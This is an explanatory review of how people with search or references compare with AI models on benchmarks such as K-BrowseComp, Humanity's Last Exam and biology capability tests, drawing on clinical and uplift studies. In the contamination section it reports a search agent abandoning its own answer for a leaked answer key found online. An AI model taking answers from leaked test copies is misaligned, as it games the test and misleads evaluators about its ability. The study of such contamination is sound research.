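People wrote 300 of the 400 questions in *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), and the rest were machine-generated. Each question had to involve something specifically Korean, rely on public web pages and take at least four steps or four separate clues. The human writers could not use language models to compose questions, but the instructions encouraged them to test drafts on models with web access.

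Claude Opus 4.7, working as a browsing agent, wrote the other 100 questions. For each one, it opened a Korean web page and worked backwards from it to a question that left out the answer, the site and the most recognizable name on the page. Each draft then had to pass three filters.

1. The agent ran several web searches. If the answer appeared in the results, the question was too easy.
2. A solver received the question together with the full source page and had to recover the answer. This removed questions that were ambiguous or that the page didn't answer.
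3. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, tried the question with web search but without direct access to the page. Both had to fail, either by answering wrongly or by declining to answer.

The agent could revise a failed draft, for up to four rounds in total. Of 268 candidate questions, 100 survived, 55 of them in the first round. Most of the 168 rejected questions failed the first filter because their answers appeared directly in search results, and at least one of the two models could solve 66. A capable model told to write hard-to-find questions mostly wrote ones that a few searches would answer. This suggests that testers shouldn't rely on a writer's claim that a question is search-resistant.

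Lee and colleagues then tested people with search access. They drew 30 questions at random from each set and gave each of the 60 to one of four native Korean speakers. The participants had 30 minutes per question and could use any ordinary search engine, but no AI assistants. The researchers compared their answers with those GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had already given to the same questions.

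| Result | People with search | GPT-5.5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, human-written questions (of 30) | 1 | 15 |
| Correct, machine-written questions (of 30) | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong answers (of 60) | 7 | 24 |
| No answer (of 60) | 44 | 10 |

The people answered 15% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 43% correctly. The people left 44 questions blank after searching for the full half hour on each. They were right on 9 of the 16 questions they did answer (56%), and GPT-5.5 was right on 26 of the 50 it answered (52%). The model led because it answered far more questions, at about the same rate of success. Someone who prefers a blank to a wrong answer might not consider the model much better.

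The sample is small. One correct answer out of 30 is consistent with a true success rate from nearly zero to about 17%, and eight out of 30 with a rate from about 12% to 46%. With only four participants, one poor or impatient searcher could also have lowered the human score considerably.

The people and GPT-5.5 also had different kinds of limits. The people had 30 minutes, while GPT-5.5 had ten searches per question and no comparable time limit. More searches might have helped GPT-5.5, although doubling the search limit for two other models lowered one score by one point and raised the other by four on a sample of 100 questions. Lee and colleagues caution that the trial doesn't measure what people could do with unlimited time, specialized tools or help from each other.

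### How filtering on failures changes the scores

GPT-5.5 led by 14 questions on the human-written set but by only three on the machine-written set, whose makers had selected questions that models fail. This kind of selection changes a comparison even when the people and models stay the same.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both answer the same 30 correctly, each answers another 20 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 30. If a tester keeps only the 50 questions that the model failed, the person scores 40% and the model scores zero. If the tester instead keeps the 50 that the person failed, the scores are reversed. The person and the model are equally knowledgeable, so the difference in their scores comes only from how the tester filtered the questions.

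A model used to filter questions seldom scores exactly zero on the final set, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and o1 scored 8.0%, although both were used to select the questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and warn that small changes near zero don't strongly indicate progress.

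Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering test items affects scores, using 18 language models. Their filtering program repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removes the items that the classifiers usually get right. An earlier version produced WinoGrande, a large collection in the style of the Winograd schemas. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

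The filter lowered nearly all scores, but it disproportionately lowered the score of the model used to filter. It also changed the models' ranking, which depended partly on which model did the filtering. The filter kept an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer.

The last finding matters for knowledge tests because a model that answers a question correctly appears to fail it if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts at writing questions for Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and the models "failed" all of them. Those 3,500 faulty questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed the filter, before any reviewer saw them. The 5% is invented, and the 70,000 attempts probably include repeated drafts, but the calculation shows how keeping only the questions that models fail can turn a small error rate into a large one.

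Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions with help from outside experts and models. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised and certified another 1,143, and left the remaining 689 as uncertain, which doesn't mean they are wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. Faulty questions therefore accounted for part of the apparent gap between models and experts.

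The filter probably also explains some of the pattern in the K-BrowseComp trial. Across the full sets, GPT-5.5 scored 46% on the human-written questions and 26% on the machine-written ones. GPT-5.5 wasn't used for filtering, but it was made by the same company as GPT-5.4-mini, which was used, and the two may well fail on similar questions.

A filter on models' failures can't explain why the people answered eight of the machine-written questions correctly but only one of the human-written ones. The people may have found the machine-written questions easier because they are longer and more often about science and technology, and because the second filter guaranteed that a single page contained the answer. The human-written questions aren't neutral either, since their writers tried to defeat direct searching and may have tested drafts on models. Neither the score of 15 against 1 on the human-written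 questions nor the score of 11 against 8 on the machine-written ones therefore shows how models and people compare on Korean web searches in general.

Removing questions that people can solve favors the model. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every question that any of three people solved within half an hour, then gave a sample of the remaining questions to new participants, who had to spend at least two hours before giving up. They solved 31% of the sample, while the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 43% on the full test. Removing the questions that people could solve quickly may explain at least part of that lead.

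### How the answers get out

Once someone posts the answer to a question online, the question can be answered by searching. Test makers often publish their questions and answers so that others can use them, and copies then spread to other sites. A model that searches the web during a test can find the answer in one of these copies. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of three search agents made by Perplexity. On about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the posted one. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole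 exam would fall by only about half a point.

A second experiment suggests that copies elsewhere matter as well. When Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell, so newer pages had been helping. But the agents still scored well above their results without search, so much of the useful information had evidently been online before the release. The questions may have been hard to answer with a quick look-up, but agents that could read many pages and combine them still benefited from searching. A patient expert with a browser would plausibly benefit too, though the experiment didn't test this.

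Searches are more likely to turn up the answers to older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked what an agent from Alibaba read while it answered medical questions. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a 2022 collection from Indian medical entrance exams, and about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025.

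The rate also depends heavily on where an agent searches. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60, while an agent called Valyu did so for none. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, the database of medical papers, but on a test made from PubMed articles its rate was 78%.

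Leaked answers don't always raise a score by much. Gemini scored 99% on the MedQA sample with search and 97% without it, so the 60 leaked answers it found added little. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% across the tests they studied. The effect should be largest on difficult tests with many leaked answers.

People with search access can also find copies of a test online. Someone who takes the test two years after its release may therefore do better than someone who took it in the first week, even if both are equally good at searching. To repeat a human baseline, testers have to ban AI models and either block these copies or check participants' browsing histories for them.

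Models can also learn answers during training. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp with every tool removed, and the best answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This measure is generous, like a pooled score, but the result is still surprising for questions intended to require hours of browsing. Even without having seen the questions, the models may know enough about minor institutions and forgotten events to recognize the answers from the clues.

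*LiveBrowseComp* builds each question around an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. This works only until developers train new models on text from those 90 days, so testers have to keep writing new questions.

### Whether search-resistant questions measure reasoning

A correct answer to a question that searching doesn't help with does not necessarily come from reasoning, though announcements of new models have often presented GPQA scores as evidence of reasoning. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's agents scored about the same on GPQA with and without search, and concluded that the models could solve most of the questions on their own.

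That result doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge, however. A model that had memorized chemistry textbooks would also score the same with and without search, because it would already know what a search would find. The way GPQA selected its questions points towards knowledge. The people who failed them were skilled in other fields and presumably reasoned well. Their most obvious disadvantage was a lack of training in the subject, which provides facts as well as practice in thinking about them.

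Humanity's Last Exam includes both questions that depend on knowing a fact and questions that can be answered by reasoning. One published example asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Nobody can deduce that number without having dissected the bird or read the work of someone who did. Another example describes a random process on a graph and asks for which kinds of graph it settles into a uniform distribution. The question defines the process, so a good mathematician could work out the answer without looking anything up. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a model could improve its score a great deal by reasoning better, without learning new facts.

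Questions built backwards from a page depend on knowledge in a less obvious way. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the searches that models made and found that more than half contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in any page it had read. The models were guessing an answer and then looking for confirmation. As in the compost heap example, they needed stored knowledge to know what to look for.

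A tester can find out whether a question is hard because of the knowledge it needs or the reasoning it takes by giving the solver the relevant facts and asking again. If the score rises sharply, the solver lacked the knowledge or couldn't find it, and if it barely changes, the reasoning was the difficulty. The second K-BrowseComp filter was nearly this experiment, and every machine-written question passed it, so those questions are hard mostly because the right page is hard to find. The hummingbird question would become trivial with the right anatomy paper open, while the graph question would probably stay hard for most people even with textbooks.

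## Trials in which people answer with and without references

The earlier formula used invented probabilities for recalling, finding and understanding an answer. Several research teams have measured how much people gain from references. Some had people answer the same questions first from memory and then with references, and others gave references to only some participants. Most participants were doctors or medical students, so the results may not carry over to law or history.

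### Doctors with a search engine and doctors with a model

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 case reports from a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 20 experienced US internists. Each report describes a real patient who was hard to diagnose, and an expert tries to work out the diagnosis before the journal reveals it.

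Two doctors with similar experience worked on every case. Each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses using only the case report, then revised the list. For the revision, one doctor, chosen at random, could use search engines and medical references. The other could use AMIE, a language model that Google had tuned for diagnosis, as well as the references. AMIE also made its own lists without a doctor. A specialist who had read the full report, but didn't know who had written each list, then checked the lists for the correct diagnosis.

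| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors from memory (both groups) | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Among the doctors who searched, top-ten accuracy rose from about 36% to a little over 44%. The correct diagnosis appeared only after searching in 37 of their 302 cases and dropped off the list in 12, a net gain of 25 cases. The difference in the top-ten column is larger, at 11 points, because the 33.6% is an average over both groups, and the doctors who went on to search happened to start out ahead of the others. They had started 23 points behind AMIE, so searching closed slightly more than a third of the gap.

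AMIE's lead is smaller if only the first diagnosis on each list counts. The doctors who searched were then five points behind AMIE and one point behind the doctors who had AMIE's help. AMIE was better mainly at including the right diagnosis somewhere on its list. Its lists were longer than the doctors', but the extra length doesn't explain the difference, because AMIE scored about the same when McDuff and colleagues counted only as many of its diagnoses as the doctor had given.

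The doctors in the search group used UpToDate, an online reference work for clinicians, in 34% of cases, Google Search in 30% and PubMed in 22%. They spent about seven minutes on each revised list. They earned market rates with no bonus for a correct diagnosis, so some may have stopped searching before they ran out of ideas.

In interviews after the trial, doctors said searching became difficult when they didn't know how to start or narrow a query. These cases are probably unusually hard to search for, because the most useful search term is the name of the disease, which the doctor doesn't know. The doctors also tended to stick to their first list. Having to write that list before searching may have made this worse, so a doctor who could search from the start might score higher than 44%.

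The doctors in the trial could see the images and tables in each report, while AMIE had only the main text. The cases are also edited puzzles with enough clues to reach the answer, and a doctor meeting a new patient doesn't have those clues. McDuff and colleagues therefore don't conclude that AMIE would be useful on its own.

Some of the published cases may also have been in AMIE's training data. On the 56 cases for which McDuff and colleagues found no overlap with that data, AMIE scored 55.4% and the doctors who searched scored 46.2%. AMIE led by about nine points on these cases, compared with about 15 on the full set. Nine points is only about five cases out of 56, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that memorized text contributed to AMIE's score.

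### Newer models on the same kind of case

AMIE is built on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and later models do much better. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, tested several models on 377 cases from the same series, published between 2015 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. Llama-3.1-405B, an older open model not tuned for medicine, had it in its top ten in 58%, about the same as AMIE.

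Buckley and colleagues compared o3's score of 84% with the 45% that doctors in McDuff's study achieved with search. Searching raised those doctors' score by eight points, only about a sixth of the gap between their score without search and o3's. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of cases only partly overlap. The scoring also differed, since Buckley and colleagues used another language model as the judge, which agreed with physicians 86% of the time. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a lead of nearly 40 points.

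Memorization doesn't seem to explain it either. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 cases from the series. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of those from after. The difference could be due to chance, but with only a few dozen cases in the later group, some effect of memorization remains possible. Even so, 73.5% is far above what doctors achieved with a search engine.

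Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on six unpublished cases to rule out memorization. Physicians in an earlier trial had worked on the same cases, and graders had scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians with ordinary references. The estimate of the model's lead is imprecise because there were so few cases, and its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 41 points.

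*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the earlier trial, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians either ordinary references or the same references plus GPT-4. Median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) then tested a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's. Their 70 physicians averaged 75% with references, 82% with the model when the physician went first, and 85% when the model went first.

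Neither trial had a group working from memory. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* didn't have one either. Students with traditional resources identified 32.4% of diagnoses, and students who also had ChatGPT identified 77.5%. The control groups in these uplift studies had the usual references, so the studies can't show how much of the 74% or the 32.4% came from the references rather than from what participants already knew.

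### Exams with the book open

Many US doctors must periodically take an exam to keep their certification, and some objected that it tested them without the references they use every day. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists, responded in 2016 with a trial to measure what difference references make.

Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to a closed-book or open-book version of the 120-question exam, with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes. The open-book groups could consult only UpToDate. Physicians averaged 79 seconds per question on the closed-book version and 110 on the open-book version, a difference of about an hour over the whole exam.

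The physicians opened UpToDate for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If all the extra time went into using it, each look-up took a little over a minute. That is enough time to check a dose or a guideline, but much less than the doctors in McDuff's study spent on each patient. In a survey afterwards, only 54% of respondents said they'd had enough time to look things up.

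ABIM (2017) concluded that an open-book format with access to UpToDate would probably have minimal effect on the pass rate. UpToDate may still have raised scores, because someone who would pass either way can answer more questions correctly with it. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how much people gain from references.

The trial gives better evidence on whether an open-book exam still separates strong from weak candidates. Test designers call this discrimination, and a question discriminates well if people who do well on the whole exam get it right much more often than people who do badly. Average discrimination was slightly higher with UpToDate (0.39) than without it (0.34). Perhaps strong candidates used it to fill small gaps in their memory, while weak candidates didn't know what to look up or couldn't apply what they found.

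Lipner and colleagues also found that both versions measured the same underlying ability. Three of the four researchers worked for ABIM, which was already planning open-book exams, though random assignment limits how much this could have affected the results. A bigger concern is that the exam didn't count towards certification, so the physicians may not have tried as hard as they would on a real exam.

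*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* (2018) compared the scores of 546 physicians who took a recertification exam in a medical subspecialty between 2013 and 2016. Those who could use references averaged 534, compared with 473 for those who couldn't.

Readers outside the field are unlikely to know the exam's scale, but the spread of scores can be estimated from the reported standard errors. If the spread was the same in both groups, the 62-point difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which would move a candidate from the middle of the closed-book group to about its 75th percentile.

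This estimate is less secure than one from a randomized trial. The researchers adjusted for each physician's score on their original certification exam, but the groups could still have differed in other ways, such as how much they had studied since. Looking things up also took time. Physicians with access were about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left, so some of them might have scored higher if they had had more time.

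Studies of students mostly find gains too. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a medical school gave a 128-question exam closed-book in 2019 and open-book in 2020. The average rose from 72.1% to 85.7%, nearly half of the possible improvement. Different students took the exam each year, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the rise. *STEM exam performance* pooled studies of exams in science and technical subjects and found an average gain of about six points, with an uncertainty range of three to nine.

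*Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, a review, cites two studies in which students did about equally well on open-book and closed-book exams. One of the studies suggested that students need practice with open-book exams before they can make good use of the book. People recruited for a human baseline may likewise need practice with the references they are given.

### Answers that searching corrects and answers it spoils

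Searching can lead people to change right answers to wrong ones as well as wrong answers to right ones, and a net gain combines the two. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) counted both kinds of change among primary care physicians. The physicians answered 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments, searched PubMed for four of them and then answered all 14 again. Where possible, the researchers chose the four so that each physician had initially got two right and two wrong.

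Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, recorded the same changes in a sample of 5,000 US adults. Each person read a simply worded description of a health problem, under 50 words long, and named up to three likely causes. They then searched the internet in any way they liked, for an average of 12 minutes, and answered again. The following rates are calculated from the counts in these two studies and in McDuff's search group.

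| Study | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, internists | 36% | 44% | 19% | 11% |
| Levine and Mehrotra, general public | 50% | 54% | 19% | 11% |
| McKibbon and colleagues, primary care physicians | 50% | 60% | 39% | 18% |

The first two rows have the same correction and spoiling rates, although one group was internists given rare diseases to identify and the other was ordinary people given mostly familiar complaints. The match is surely partly a coincidence, but it shows that the internists' net gain was twice as large because they started with more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil. The gain from searching therefore depends partly on the starting score, even when people are equally successful at searching.

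The physicians in McKibbon's study corrected more wrong answers and also changed more right answers to wrong ones. A likely reason is that their questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who gave up a wrong answer got the right one. On an open question, a person who drops a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among thousands. We therefore can't use correction rates from yes-or-no tests to estimate how well people would do on open questions.

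The physicians in this study also answered ten questions a second time without searching. Their average score on these barely changed, from 65.4% to 64.6%, which suggests that a second look alone adds little. The improvement in trials like McDuff's, in which everyone answered twice, therefore probably came from the references.

### What makes the gain larger or smaller

How much searching helps depends on the kind of question, even when the same people run the same searches. Levine and Mehrotra also asked their participants how urgently the person in the description needed care. Searching raised the share of correct diagnoses by four percentage points but left the share of correct urgency answers at about 74%. Urgency is probably harder to look up, because a website can list the causes of chest pain but the reader still has to judge whether a particular pain can wait until tomorrow.

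An earlier protocol by van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, sums up several trials with very different gains:

- In a trial by Hersh, medical and nursing students went from 45% to 76% correct after searching a database of medical papers. Some of the questions were in the style of an exam.
- In a second trial by Hersh, medical and nurse practitioner students went from 32% to 46%.
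- In a trial by Westbrook, 75 doctors and nurses went from 29% to 50% with a system that searched six sources.
- In a trial by McKibbon and Fridsma, 23 clinicians went from 39% to 41% using whichever sources they preferred.

The last group spent 13 minutes on each question, longer than the doctors in McDuff's study, but gained only two points, or one more correct answer out of 46. The gains varied too much between trials to give a standard figure for what a search engine adds. Because the trials used different questions, people and databases, nobody can say which difference caused the variation.

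Prior knowledge seems to help more in some trials than in others. In Hersh's second trial, the nurse practitioner students gained only three points, so the medical students must have accounted for most of the overall gain. But Westbrook found that groups of clinicians that differed when answering from memory no longer differed significantly after searching. Both results make sense if references can make up for differences in what people remember but can't replace the training needed to understand them.

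The internists in McDuff's study may also have improved more in their own field. Compared with the average of both groups before they had any help, their scores were about 13 points higher on internal medicine cases and five points higher on neurology cases. There were only 42 neurology cases, so five points is a difference of two cases.

Training mattered much more than searching in Levine and Mehrotra's results. To check the descriptions, they gave them to 21 primary care physicians, who answered from memory and named the correct diagnosis 95.7% of the time. Members of the public scored 54% after searching, only four points higher than before. The physicians were therefore about 42 points ahead on these questions. Comparing a model with novices who can search would show very little about whether it matches medical expertise.

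The members of the public who searched also didn't become more confident in their answers. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching inflated people's confidence about unrelated topics, whereas Levine and Mehrotra asked about the problem people had just looked up. About 85% of those who searched kept their original diagnosis, so many may have been looking only for confirmation.

The most direct evidence is on the effect of time limits. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave 16 clinical questions to 109 people, mostly final-year medical students. The participants first answered from memory, then searched a collection of about 733,000 medical papers, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. After each answer, they said whether they had had enough time.

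| How the searcher rated the time available | Correct from memory | Correct after searching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Just enough | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| More than enough | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

People who felt rushed gained about a third as much as people who felt they had time to spare, and they were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Part of this difference probably arises because people who quickly find a clear answer say they had plenty of time. The researchers assigned the time limits at random but grouped these results by how people felt, so the table probably exaggerates how much a few more minutes would help.

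The conditions also favored searchers. A physician on the research team had checked that the collection contained at least one relevant paper for every question, an assurance that doctors don't have with real patients. The participants worked unsupervised on their own computers, so some could have looked things up during the memory stage, but they averaged only 34 seconds per question at that stage, which left little time to do so.

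These results make the seven minutes in McDuff's trial seem short for a rare disease that an expert discusses over several pages. The doctors who scored 44% searched for about as long as a busy doctor might. No group had an afternoon for each case, so the trial can't show whether longer searches would have raised the doctors' score to AMIE's 59%, let alone to the 84% of a later model.

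## Experts and novices with the internet on tests written for models

Levine and Mehrotra's searchers did much worse than doctors working from memory, even though most of the complaints were familiar. AI developers test their models on much harder questions, and researchers have now given some of those questions to people with a browser.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups on biology tests: novices with the internet, novices with the internet and language models, experts with the internet, and models on their own. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that created most of the tests.

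### How the study worked

Ten people answered the written questions. All were self-described novices in biology, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and sociology. They alternated between questions on which they could use the internet but no AI and questions on which they could also use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A good searcher therefore raised the scores both with and without AI, which makes the difference between those scores more reliable.

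Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer exercises of up to 13 hours. Each person worked either with a model or without one, so nobody could use what they had learned with a model to answer a question without one. However, one group could by chance have been more able than the other.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On the three tests with the clearest comparisons, novices had up to 90 minutes per question.

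The three tests are the Virology Capabilities Test and two others in the same style, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Each question lists four to ten statements about practical laboratory work. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. The virology test is designed to be hard to answer by searching, so a person with search access would do worse on it than on a general quiz.

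### How far the internet took the novices

With the internet alone, the novices answered 5.1% of the virology questions correctly, and the experts answered 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored 10.4% and the experts 31.0%. The novices scored about a quarter to a third as high as the experts, despite having much more time.

These scores are low partly because guessing rarely works. A blind guess is right about 6% of the time on a question with four statements, 1.6% with six and 0.1% with ten. Zhang and colleagues had no group working from memory, so we can't tell exactly how much searching raised the scores, but on the virology test it can't have added more than about five points.

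All-or-nothing scoring also makes the gap between novices and experts look wider. If every question had six statements that were equally hard to judge, someone who judged each statement correctly with probability *p* would get the whole question right with probability *p*⁶. The experts' score of 22.2% would then correspond to judging 78% of statements correctly, and the novices' 5.1% to judging 61%, while guessing would give 50%. By this rough measure, the novices' accuracy was about two fifths of the way from chance to the experts' accuracy, although they got less than a quarter as many questions right.

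The novices' scores are also imprecise. Ten novices answered the virology sample of 60 questions, with two people on each question, so the 5.1% comes from a handful of correct answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that human baselines should be statistically robust, which a baseline from ten people is not. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but another ten novices could easily have scored 2% or 10%.

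According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist answered questions chosen to match their own specialty. They would presumably have scored lower on the whole test. Even with this advantage and the internet, they missed nearly four questions in five.

GPQA, the "Google-proof" science test, shows a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a web page that also covers other tests, reports that on GPQA's 198 most challenging questions, experts with doctorates scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Each question has four options. Allowing for guesses as before, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. GPQA's makers selected questions that such non-experts had failed, which widens the gap.

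### Whether a searcher needs only patience

Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it. On most of the tests, people with models scored higher as time went on. Zhang and colleagues describe the internet-only scores as "largely static", even though some of the tests allowed four or six hours per question.

This is evidence that searchers need more than patience. More time helps people find the right page, but the novices may have been unable to recognize or use it after opening it.

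They may also have stopped trying. Participants could submit early if they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hour mark, and most of those on the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Overconfidence may have given them less reason to keep searching, since internet-only participants averaged only about 35% when they said they were 100% sure.

Taking time to search seems to help people with more training. In the time-pressure study by van der Vegt and colleagues, participants were mostly medical students, and they gained more from searching when they felt they had enough time.

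In one of the longer exercises in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers gave every participant the key published paper and time to study it. Participants with only the internet scored 58%, and those who also had models scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think that providing the paper turned a search task into a reading task.

These participants had technical backgrounds, and graders gave partial credit, so the 58% isn't comparable with the 5.1% on the virology test. The score still suggests that technically trained people can learn a lot from a specialist source once they have it, so finding the source may be harder for them than understanding it.

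### Why a novice with a model does worse than the model

Using models raised the novices' scores a great deal. Novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology test and 41.3% on the human pathogen test, higher than the experts on both. On the molecular biology test, the experts still scored higher, with 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tests, models made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the scores. Their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a little more than threefold.

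The novices who had models would often have scored higher by copying the model's answer. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of these novices. On the human pathogen test, they only matched the average model alone, which scored 41.1%.

Most participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't tell whether a web page is right will also have trouble telling whether a model's answer is right. In the study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice's score with a model therefore shows how much the model helps that person, and it can greatly understate the model's knowledge.

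### Experts against models, then and now

The models in this study date from 2025. SecureBio reported that o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions matched to their specialties.

By April 2026, a version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested shortly before its release had outscored every expert on all three tests. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June and scored about 54% on the virology test and 60% on the molecular biology test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave scores for 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download.

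| Test | Experts with the internet | Novices with 2025 models | GPT-5.5 alone | Best open model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% | 59.3% |

The 56.4% comes from the text-only questions in a newer version of the virology test. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions, so the model's lead is about the same size either way.

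Reflection AI ran the knowledge tests on these open models without tools, while the experts could search the web. The models' lead might have been larger if both had followed the same rules. The experts were answering questions in their own specialties, so the result concerns depth of knowledge as well as breadth. On these tests, at least, current models beat an expert who has web search and up to half an hour.

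The time limit matters more for the experts than for the novices. Experts can understand what they find, so they are the most likely to gain from a whole afternoon with the literature, but they didn't have that long. They also couldn't ask colleagues, as many scientists would first do when an experiment goes wrong. A team of virologists with a day per question might score far above 22%.

Individual experts' scores are also imprecise, because many experts answered only part of a test. SecureBio notes that one expert outscored GPT-5.5 on a fourth test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, but answered only two questions. With so few questions, one lucky or unlucky answer can move an expert above or below the model.

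Models usually did better alone than novices did with their help, and Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions.

The evidence for this is weak. The sample had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers, and the novices led by little more than one question. Some participants also found exam questions posted online in full. The researchers therefore stopped collecting answers for this test early, but one or two leaked answers would be enough to explain the lead. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was scoring 61.4% on the exam, according to Artificial Analysis, so a novice working with a current model would have much less room to improve on the model's score.

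### Practical work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested people on laboratory work itself rather than on questions about it. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on a series of practical tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025.

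The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The trial had too few successes to show whether models helped. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Given the low rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

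Other results were more favorable to the models. On one of the three core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the virology questions, by comparison, models raised novices' scores more than fivefold.

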